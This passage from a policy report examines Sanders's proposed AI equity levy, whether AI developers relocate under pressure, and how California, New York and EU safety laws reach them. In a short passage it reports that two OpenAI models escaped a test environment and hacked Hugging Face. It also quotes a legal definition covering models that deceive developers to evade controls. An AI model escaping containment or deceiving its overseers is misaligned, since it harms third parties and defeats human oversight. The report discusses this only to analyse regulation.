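The earlier shareholders have lost $50 billion to the Treasury. They would gain from raising the money only if it added more than $200 billion to the company's value, twice the amount raised. A foreign rival's shareholders would gain if the same investment added more than $100 billion. This problem doesn't arise when the company pays for projects by borrowing or from its own profits, because the Treasury then bears half the cost and takes half the gain. But young developers depend heavily on selling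 shares, so this clause would probably do more lasting damage to investment than the original levy.

The levy could also move computing abroad if it doesn't reach foreign companies. Outside investors could then fund a separate company that builds a data centre in Abu Dhabi and rents it to the developer. An American company doing the same in Texas would owe half its shares once its receipts passed $200 million. Congress could remove much of this incentive by dropping the levy on shares issued later, but the government's stake would then shrink as companies raised more money.

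### What a developer would have to move

The bill's anti-inversion clause uses two tests like those in Senator Durbin's bill. A foreign company that takes over an American AI developer counts as American if either of these is true:

- the developer's former shareholders own more than half of it;
- its managers run it mainly from the United States, and at least 25 per cent of its staff, pay, assets or income is there.

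Reaching 25 per cent on any one of those four measures is enough. A company is exempt from both tests if it qualifies for the existing exception for substantial business in its new home country.

For the $1.75 trillion company, the possible routes look like this.

| Route | What the company would need | What would move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge with a foreign company | A partner worth at least $1.75 trillion, and a real share of top management outside the United States | The parent company and some executives |
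| Build up a new home country | A quarter of its staff, pay, tangible assets and customer income in that country | A quarter of the company |
| Start again abroad | Researchers who resign and found a new foreign company | People and know-how |

The first route is almost unavailable, because hardly any foreign company is that large. If one agreed, the research could stay in San Francisco. The management test is met only when "substantially all" of the senior executives are in the United States, so moving some of them abroad might be enough, unless the Treasury wrote stricter regulations. Keeping the executives in the United States and moving everything else would be much harder, because a developer with many American customers would struggle to get its American income below 25 per cent.

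The second route would move real work abroad, though not necessarily to a place with weak safety rules, and the usual tax havens are too small to qualify. The third route is the most open because the clause applies to a foreign company that acquires substantially all of an American developer's property, and a new company that hired away the developer's researchers would have acquired none of it.

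The anti-inversion clause, like the levy, takes effect 90 days after enactment, and it has no rule for mergers completed before then. Only existing law would apply to those mergers, and under that law a foreign partner worth about $440 billion could be large enough for an inversion to work. But Pfizer and Allergan expected their merger to take most of a year, so a developer would have to start well before Congress voted. The government could also block the deal on national security grounds. After the levy, the Treasury could vote against a merger.

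Companies could prepare for the levy more easily by borrowing to pay dividends, without moving anything. If the $1.75 trillion company borrowed $400 billion and paid it out before the levy, its shares would be worth about $1.35 trillion, and the Treasury's half would be worth $675 billion instead of $875 billion. The bill counts shares that a company buys back as if they still existed, but it has no similar rule for dividends. Few lenders would finance a payout that large for a developer with operating losses, though Alphabet could do it more easily.

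### How far the bill reaches foreign companies

Sanders describes a levy on the largest AI companies in America, but the bill defines a taxable company as "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI receipts. The definition doesn't require the company to be American or the receipts to come from the United States. Read literally, the bill would require TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, to give half its shares to the US Treasury.

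A court would be unlikely to read it that way. American courts generally assume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise, and the anti-inversion clause would serve little purpose if foreign companies owed the levy anyway. The levy would also be close to impossible to enforce abroad. The bill overrides the bylaws of the company that has to issue the shares, which Congress can do to a Delaware company but not in practice to a Taiwanese one, and foreign courts don't usually collect American taxes.

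A foreign developer with a large laboratory in California is a harder case. The literal wording covers it, and Congress could plausibly claim authority over it. If the levy applied, founders who wanted to escape it would have to put the laboratory abroad as well as incorporate there. If it didn't apply, they could incorporate in London and still hire in San Francisco. An unclear definition could therefore drive away more research than a clear exemption for foreign companies, though the exemption would make the levy easier for new developers to avoid.

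### What supporters and critics want from ownership

Sen. Bernie Sanders wants control as well as money. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argues that people's collective knowledge made AI possible and that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". He might count a fall in investment as a success, but development moving abroad would defeat his own aim because the commission would have no vote in a new foreign company.

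The fund's payments to the public may take a long time to arrive. Sanders's office expects a fund worth $7 trillion to pay out 5 per cent a year, or more than $1,000 a person. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to make these payments, and Roll Call reports that Sanders expects them to come from company dividends. To provide that 5 per cent, or $350 billion, companies would have to pay about $700 billion in total dividends, since private shareholders own the other half. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that AI companies probably won't pay normal dividends "for a very long time". Government directors could press for dividends sooner, but the companies would then have less to spend on chips.

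Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, makes the clearest prediction of flight. He told The Center Square that tech companies are highly mobile and that the levy could lead them to move offshore or leave those that stayed at a disadvantage. The danger to companies that stay is more convincing than the danger of flight. A developer that has already handed over shares can't get them back by leaving, while the levy on later shares would give foreign rivals an advantage every time the developer raised money. Magness also doubts the $7 trillion estimate, because the levy would lower the companies' value.

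Most of the other critics worry about what the government would do with its power. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He could "almost support" it for that reason, but warned that a government that controlled AI could use it for surveillance and censorship. American Action Forum expects companies to compete for political favour, and doubts that directors with the same official goals at every developer could avoid coordinating the developers.

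The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected to The Center Square that the companies' present owners would keep control, and that the government would have "a conflict of interest when it comes time to regulate them". He would rather tax the companies and build a separate public AI system. He probably underestimates how much control half the votes would give the government, but the conflict of interest is a serious problem for safety. If releasing a dangerous model would raise the value of the government's shares, officials would have a reason to allow it. Supervision could then weaken even if no developer moved abroad.

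Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute raises a similar concern about a government that regulates, buys from and investigates companies it partly owns. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, also reports that DeHaven objects to comparing the plan with the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, because those governments owned or controlled the oil before they sold it. Sanders replies in effect that the public already has a claim on AI, because developers trained their models on its books, songs and conversations. Even investors who accept this fairness argument may fear a second levy.

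### Public stakes that companies agree to

President Trump has also shown interest in public ownership, telling reporters in June that it would be "a beautiful thing" to make Americans partners in AI (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). His officials discussed stakes that companies would give up voluntarily. Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

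In April, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. By July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), it was considering giving the government 5 per cent of its shares and wanted other developers to do the same. Tom's Hardware values that stake at about $42.6 billion and notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't said they would join. Anthropic has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and accounts that would give people capital before AI displaces their jobs. But according to Quartz (2026), it wasn't discussing a government stake in the company with the administration in June.

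The nearest precedent is the 9.9 per cent stake that the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

| | Intel | OpenAI's idea | Sanders's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government's share | 9.9% | 5% | 50% |
| How it gets the shares | Exchange for federal funding | Donation | Compulsory levy |
| What the company gets | $8.9 billion | No payment | No payment |
| Government's say | No board seat, and it generally votes with the board | Not settled | Half the votes, and board seats |

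Axios reports that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, during a broad rise in chip stocks. Intel received money and kept control, so the deal gave other companies little reason to leave the country. If OpenAI donated a 5 per cent stake, its shareholders would lose 5 per cent of their holdings once. That loss is small compared with the value of staying in the United States, and OpenAI's consent would make a second, larger demand seem less likely.

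Companies may not consent freely. When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its strongest models widely. Semafor suggests that export controls on Anthropic's models could become a step towards a public stake. If a government can delay a product until the company hands over shares, investors will see a negotiated stake as much like a tax. They may then fear further demands, as Vernon's mine owners did.

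Even a small government stake in an AI company creates a conflict of interest. The government already has a financial interest in these companies through the 21 per cent profit tax, which gives it a larger claim on their future profits than a 5 per cent shareholding would. But the tax applies to every profitable company, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Anthropic or Google. Taking stakes in all the leading developers, as OpenAI proposes, would reduce the favouritism, though the government would still profit if they released models sooner.

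None of these plans is close to becoming law. In August, BillTrack50 (2026) listed Sanders as his bill's only sponsor and showed no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Unless the bill passes first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. According to Axios, a deal for stakes in AI developers would probably need an act of Congress too. Sanders told the Associated Press, in a story that Newsday carried, that he would "absolutely" make AI ownership part of his campaigning. If he reintroduces the bill, founders will have had months of warning. Those who expect to pass $200 million in sales already have a reason to consider where to incorporate.

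## What have AI companies done when governments pressed them?

No government has yet taxed a frontier AI developer heavily enough to test whether it would leave. But since 2023 governments have investigated AI companies, regulated them and blocked their deals. Several companies have hinted that they might go elsewhere, though their later actions are better evidence than those hints.

### OpenAI's talk of leaving California

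OpenAI started as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business arm into a more conventional for-profit company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. *OpenAI denies that it’s weighing a ‘last-ditch’ California exit amid regulatory pressure* (Loizos, 2025) reports that Bonta was investigating whether the plan broke the law on charitable trusts. According to The Decoder, the new structure was a condition of a $19 billion funding deal.

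In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave" (Hoodline, *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat*, 2025). Both accounts can be true, since executives can discuss an option without planning to use it.

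Leaving California would have risked losing researchers, who were concentrated in San Francisco and could have found jobs at rival laboratories if they refused to move. Bonta's powers also cover out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit was already a Delaware corporation, so moving the head office to Texas would probably not have ended his claim over charitable assets built up in San Francisco.

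The two sides settled on 27 October 2025. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to keep both the nonprofit's and the new company's headquarters in California. Sam Altman had assured Bonta about two weeks earlier that OpenAI would stay and expand, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Asianet Newsable summarises. In his public statement, Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay among the concessions he had won.

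The promise is weaker than it sounds. It is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit board's freedom to pursue its mission, so a board that judged a move necessary could argue that the agreement allowed it. The firmest obligation is for the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. That is enough time to go to court but far too little to negotiate a new deal. The clause also covers only headquarters, so OpenAI could comply while putting every new research team in London. Critics quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) had wider concerns about the settlement and called it full of holes.

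The agreement also credits much of OpenAI's growth to being in California, where it had access to "talent and ideas". A company trying to please a state official would write that anyway, but it is consistent with OpenAI staying in California after it got its restructuring. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether Bonta asked for less because he feared OpenAI would leave, though his wanting the promise in writing suggests he thought that was possible.

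### The exodus that California's safety laws were supposed to cause

A year earlier, OpenAI had made a similar prediction about California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024 to oppose it, warning that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. OpenAI asked for federal rules instead, which is at least consistent with the worry about people leaving the state.

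Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. He also dismissed the idea that companies would leave, because the bill applied to developers doing business in California wherever their offices were. Wiener had the stronger argument, but it was never tested because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

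Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. The month before, OpenAI's head of global affairs had asked him to let developers satisfy state law by following federal or international safety frameworks (Lehane, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). More than a year after the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco, and both have asked California for stricter rules.

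Two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 did not require anyone to report the incident. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that posed a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*).

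These requests may be partly self-interested. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought preventing harm might be only part of OpenAI's intention, and raises the possibility that stricter rules would protect OpenAI from competitors. Either way, a company that expects to leave a state has little reason to help write its laws.

Other states have followed California, which makes moving within the country less useful. New York passed its own safety law in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to a press release from the California State Senate. Massachusetts has considered making large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic took a different side from Google and OpenAI on that proposal. So far, the companies have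 fought over these laws in the state capitals rather than moving.

In July 2024 Elon Musk threatened to move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas, citing a state law on schools and pupils' gender identity, and he carried out the threat. But his AI company, xAI, kept its main offices in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2025 while it built data centres in Memphis. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law on disclosing training data. Musk had been willing to move a head office out of anger at a government, so his decision to leave the AI researchers where they were suggests that AI research may be less likely to move than a head office.

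### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has put more severe pressure on Anthropic than California has put on any AI company. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. In June the company switched off two of its best models to comply with a Commerce Department letter on foreign access. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these clashes could disrupt its wider business, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026).

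Anthropic still chose to go public in the United States that autumn. This is good evidence that a frontier developer will put up with a lot from its home government. It is weaker evidence about taxes, because moving abroad would not have restored Anthropic's military contracts and would have worsened its export-control problems. A company that could avoid a large tax bill by leaving would have more to gain from moving.

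### Threats and missing products in the European Union

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. He objected to a draft that might have treated general-purpose models as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced a Dublin office that September and has expanded it since.

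OpenAI's threat may still have had an effect, even though the company retreated from it. OpenAI was also lobbying European officials, and the final Act did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk. The law had therefore become easier to comply with by the time OpenAI had to decide whether it could operate under it. In 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. Meta refused to sign and continued doing business in Europe.

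At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for users to object to the use of their data.

Companies have often released AI products late in the Union, or not at all.

| Product | Left out of the EU from | Reason given or reported | Reached the EU |
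| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator | July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | June 2024 | Irish request not to train on Europeans' posts | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | June 2024 | EU competition law | Spring 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Mid-2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation | Licences still excluded EU companies in April 2025 |
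| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | Compliance work | February 2025 |

In these cases, the companies withheld products from Europe but did not relocate any development, although opponents of regulation sometimes cite the cases as evidence that strict rules drive AI away. The cases show that companies will give up customers for a while, and most European users got the products between two and ten months late. Engineers had already built most of the products outside the Union. Meta kept its Paris laboratory, home to many of the researchers behind the original Llama, while its licence barred European companies from using the newer models.

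A developer could respond the same way to a high European token tax, by withholding its product from Europeans while the same people kept training the same model in California.

### Manus left China, and China pursued it

The clearest case of an AI company moving to another country is Manus, which makes AI agents. The Beijing company Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025 and raised $75 million a month later in a round led by the Californian investor Benchmark.

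The move took only a few months. According to UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, the founders replaced the Beijing-centred structure with a Cayman Islands holding company and a Singapore operating company. By early July they had moved the headquarters and more than 40 core technical staff to Singapore. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the Chinese business site TMTPost that the company had about 120 people in China at the time and was laying off many of them.

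None of the reported reasons for leaving was a tax.

- The US Treasury was examining whether Benchmark's investment broke new American limits on funding Chinese AI.
- Manus wanted to use American models such as Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026).
- KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* cites reports that the founders mainly wanted less exposure to tightening Chinese regulation.
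- Some observers suspected that the company wanted Nvidia chips. Manus denied this to reporters, saying that it didn't develop large language models and so didn't need them (Malay Mail, 2025).

A foreign government's rules influenced Manus's move at least as much as its own government's rules did. The company went where it could get American money and technology, and weaker safety rules don't appear to have been a motive.

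In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. The Chinese government opened a review in January and later barred two founders from leaving the country. On 27 April 2026 it prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the announcement was one line long and gave no reasons.

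The legal basis was China's security review of foreign investment, although the company being sold was Singaporean. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business rather than where its holding company is based. Manus's engineers had developed the core technology in China, and its founders, data and commercial roots were Chinese too. Zhou thinks relocating to Singapore won't protect such a company, and that Manus's apparent attempt to avoid Chinese regulation probably counted against it.

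Undoing the purchase looked impractical at first. Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team and its investors had been paid, as Gordon (2026) reported in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal shows how far*. But in July Tencent and other early investors were planning to buy Manus back for at least $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Tencent in talks to become Singapore-based AI startup Manus' largest shareholder* (2026). Manus announced in August that it was independent again, and in October it raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026) that Chinese capital now dominated the ownership. The government has lifted the travel bans.

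Manus hasn't moved back to China, but part of its expansion is now there. All 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing, and it is developing a product for the Chinese market. Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reported on 3 December that it still had a hundred-odd employees in Singapore and had kept its operations in Japan and San Francisco. Its new ownership could bring back one of its old problems, because in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, wherever they operate.

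The Manus case supports both sides of the argument about levies. The young AI company moved its most important engineers out of China within about three months of raising money, and the Chinese government did not stop it. The government was later able to stop the founders from selling the company to their chosen buyer, partly because they were in China and it could keep them there, which an American government couldn't easily do. Manus was also far easier to move than a frontier laboratory because it built its product on other companies' models and didn't have thousands of staff or giant training clusters.

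Beijing has since made such moves harder with new rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026 (Cheng, 2026, *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*). Gordon expects some Chinese founders to respond by setting up abroad from the start, because staying in China means giving up American money and chips, and leaving later risks an investigation.

Other AI companies with Chinese founders have moved too. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated videos, moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles a few years before Manus left Beijing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have expanded into Singapore but kept their existing headquarters. No frontier developer is known to have moved its laboratory to another country to escape a tax or a safety rule.

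### Why an empty list of departures is weak evidence

A threat to leave is weak evidence of whether a company will go, because companies that would leave and companies that never would both gain from making a government nervous. Laying off staff at home and moving engineers abroad, as Manus did, is much more convincing because it costs money. No frontier developer has done anything like that.

But governments often gave way before developers' threats to leave could be tested. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and the state later passed a milder law, SB 53, while the European Union softened its draft AI Act. As a result, developers have mostly faced laws they could tolerate. Their decision to stay under SB 53 is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to SB 1047, let alone to a heavy tax.

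The sums also differ greatly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic would owe about $2.2 billion a year under a 10 per cent compute tax, based on its spending in the second quarter of 2026, and Senator Sanders's bill would take half of the company. The $19 billion that depended on OpenAI's restructuring is closer in scale, but OpenAI could not have relied on leaving California to secure it.

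There have also been few cases. Even if governments and frontier developers had clashed seriously ten times, independently, and no laboratory had left, that would not rule out a risk of roughly one in four per clash. With a 26 per cent chance of a departure each time, ten clashes would still pass without one about one time in twenty. The real cases are less informative than these hypothetical ones because they involve the same few companies and are less severe than the proposed levies.

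The evidence is weakest on companies that never opened in a place. The available signs don't suggest that many have stayed away from California, whose share of American start-up investment rose sharply while voters were considering Proposition 40. Strict rules don't always deter founders either. Yann LeCun, who left Meta as its chief AI scientist at the end of 2025, chose Paris for his new AI company's headquarters, which put it under the EU's AI Act from its first day.

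## Would development end up under weaker safety rules?

Places with low taxes don't always have weak safety rules, though opponents of AI levies often assume they do. The United Arab Emirates has both, but Ireland has low taxes and is subject to the European Union's AI Act. Many safety rules also apply to anyone who sells in a place, so a developer that leaves for tax reasons may still have to follow the rules of the place it left.

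### Tax and safety rules vary separately

The table shows the position in late 2026. American state taxes come on top of federal ones.

| Place | Main tax on profits | Top tax on pay | Binding safety rules for frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal law | 21% | 37% | None |
| California | 8.84% | 13.3% | SB 53: published safety plans and incident reports |
| New York | 7.25% | 10.9% | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
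| Texas | None, but a small tax on revenue after some costs | None | Bans on some harmful uses, nothing specific to frontier models |
| Ireland | 12.5%, or 15% for the largest groups | About 52% | EU AI Act |
| United Kingdom | 25% | 45% | None specific to frontier models |
| Singapore | 17%, often less with incentives | 24% | None, only voluntary guidelines |
| Japan | About 31% | About 55% | A 2025 law without penalties |
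| United Arab Emirates | 9%, or 15% for the largest groups | None | None |
| China | 25%, or 15% for approved technology companies | 45% | Security assessment and registration before public release |

Of the six foreign places, only Singapore and the Emirates have both low taxes and no binding safety rules. Inside the EU, a company can cut its tax on profits from about 30 per cent to 9 per cent by moving from Germany to Hungary, but it remains under the same AI Act. Ireland taxes companies lightly but high salaries heavily, so it is a better place for a developer to report profits than to move its researchers.

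Britain and Japan are the opposite case, with fairly high taxes and little binding law on frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but only with developers' agreement. Despite this light regulation, a survey cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* found that 43 per cent of British technology founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad, and linked this to shortages of capital and specialist staff. The survey was not limited to AI founders, and those considering a move may not make one.

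China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. They cover political content as well as safety, and they exempt research on systems that aren't offered to the Chinese public. American developers are very unlikely to move there, so China matters here mainly because their rivals are based there.

The United States already has weak safety rules for frontier AI. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the federal government doesn't regulate frontier development, while the EU, California and New York do. Texas passed a Responsible AI Governance Act, which Built In's *State AI Regulations* counts among the most notable state laws, but it mostly bans deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A developer that moved from Austin to Singapore would leave behind almost no law written for frontier models.

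Congress could change this comparison even if no developer moves. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a third plan, from a frontier developer, to write the state laws into federal law before overriding them. Depending on which version passes, developers in San Francisco could face much stricter rules or hardly any in 2028.

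### Which rules follow the developer and which follow the customer

The EU AI Act's rules depend mostly on where a model is sold. Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever the company is based. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi that sells a model to a French bank has the same duties as Mistral in Paris, and under Article 54 it must also appoint a representative in the Union. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

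The penalties are large enough to matter. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue would be about $2 billion.

California's SB 53 follows the developer. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It doesn't mention where the training took place or who the customers are. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties:

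- They must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.
- They must send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

So on paper, a developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin or London would still be covered. In practice, California would need some connection to the company. For released models, sales to Californians would probably be enough. The US Supreme Court accepted something similar in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how pigs are raised for meat sold in the state, even on farms elsewhere. But California's courts generally presume that state laws don't govern conduct outside the state, so the duties on internal use would be harder to enforce against a laboratory in London.

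The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (section 1425), so a developer with no office in New York is covered as soon as it offers its model there. Section 1428 bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the supervising office's operating costs.

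That payment is a small levy, and a developer can't avoid it by moving to Abu Dhabi unless it also stops serving New Yorkers. The law also requires a new statement whenever a model's ownership changes. If a developer sold its model to an Irish subsidiary to save tax, it would have to report the change to New York, which would give a safety regulator a record of the profit shifting.

The three laws apply differently depending on what moves.

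| Situation | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A San Francisco laboratory trains in Abu Dhabi and sells everywhere | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The whole laboratory moves to Abu Dhabi and sells everywhere | Applies | Probably applies | Applies |
| A San Francisco laboratory uses an unreleased model internally | Disputed | Applies | Only if some of the work is in New York |
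| A laboratory in Abu Dhabi uses an unreleased model internally | Disputed | Applies on paper, but hard to enforce | Only if some of the work is in New York |

A compute tax would most likely lead to the response in the first row, which changes nothing in any column. The safety rules that apply to development would change little unless a levy moved the laboratory, not just its next data centre.

### What a market-access rule misses

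A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells in a country, so it has the least effect before a developer has anything to sell. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The preamble also leaves out models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if that use isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so whether those duties apply when such a model is used only internally is open to argument.

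Developers that plan to sell in Europe have some duties during development. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to assess risks at several points during development. A laboratory that does not plan to sell in Europe could ignore all of this.

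The Hugging Face hack showed that AI can pose real risks before release. It began inside a test environment, before there was any sale to trigger a market-access rule. California's SB 53 does cover internal use, but the state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

That is because the definition covers only incidents where a stolen or uncontrolled model causes death or injury, where a catastrophic risk materialises (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage), or where a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York copied the definition almost word for word, so its law probably wouldn't have required the same hack to be reported either. Developers there will have to report incidents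 within 72 hours, against 15 days in California, but only if the incidents meet that definition.

A developer that moved its laboratory to the Emirates would therefore escape fairly limited legal requirements. It would stop sending California meaningful summaries about its internal models, unless it chose to continue. Its staff would probably lose SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers, because that protection is part of California's labour code. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

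But California is still building its system. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices, and government bodies check the companies' claims about them. If the state strengthens those checks, as Ziosi recommends, a laboratory that left in 2027 might escape only light duties at first but much stricter ones in 2030.

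A country that regulates only the companies adapting a foreign AI model for local customers can also make the final product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model.

Suppose a developer and a local company share revenue equally. Each earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without a rule, each adds half a unit, so the product has one unit of safety and the developer makes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The government then requires the local company to make sure the product has at least 0.9 units. The product will now have 0.9 units even if the developer does nothing, so the developer adds none and makes 0.9. Safety falls from 1 unit to 0.9, and the local company pays for all 0.9 units.

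A stricter threshold would avoid the fall in this example, although the local company might abandon the product. The paper's more reliable remedy is to regulate the developer as well, which supports the EU's approach of regulating foreign developers directly. But the paper isn't about location, and it assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which is more plausible for a bank than for someone who wants an unrestricted chatbot.

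### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber is a clear example of a technology company moving risky work away from a safety rule. On 14 December 2016, it began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco, with employees behind the wheel, but refused to apply for California's testing permit. The permit cost $150 and would have required Uber to report crashes and each time a human driver had to take over. A week later, California cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber cars. The next day, Uber trucked its cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them.

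On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the immediate cause was that the safety driver had been looking at a phone instead of the road. It also blamed Uber's poor safety management and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

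The case shows that a company can move equipment quickly when a welcoming place is nearby, and that it may leave over a rule that, like SB 53, mostly requires disclosure. But the permit might not have prevented the crash. California required test drivers to monitor the car and be ready to take over, but it allowed a single driver, who could still have broken the rule by looking at a phone. Uber's engineers mostly stayed where they were, and in 2017 the company accepted a California permit after all. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a laboratory in San Francisco that runs its most dangerous tests in another country.

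### Factories, banks and ships

The most direct evidence of harm moving abroad comes from lead pollution. In 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air by 90%. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) found that the recycling of American car batteries, which releases lead, then shifted towards Mexico. The air became cleaner near American recycling plants, while more babies were born with low birth weights near Mexican ones.

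Industries in general do move to places with weaker rules, but only to a limited extent. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. For the 20 industries whose pollution costs rose most, those costs explained more than half of the growth in trade. But pollution from American manufacturing fell by about 60 per cent over three decades while output rose by 70 per cent. *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from US Manufacturing* (Levinson, 2009) showed that this happened mostly because factories became cleaner, and that moving dirty industries abroad played at most a minor part.

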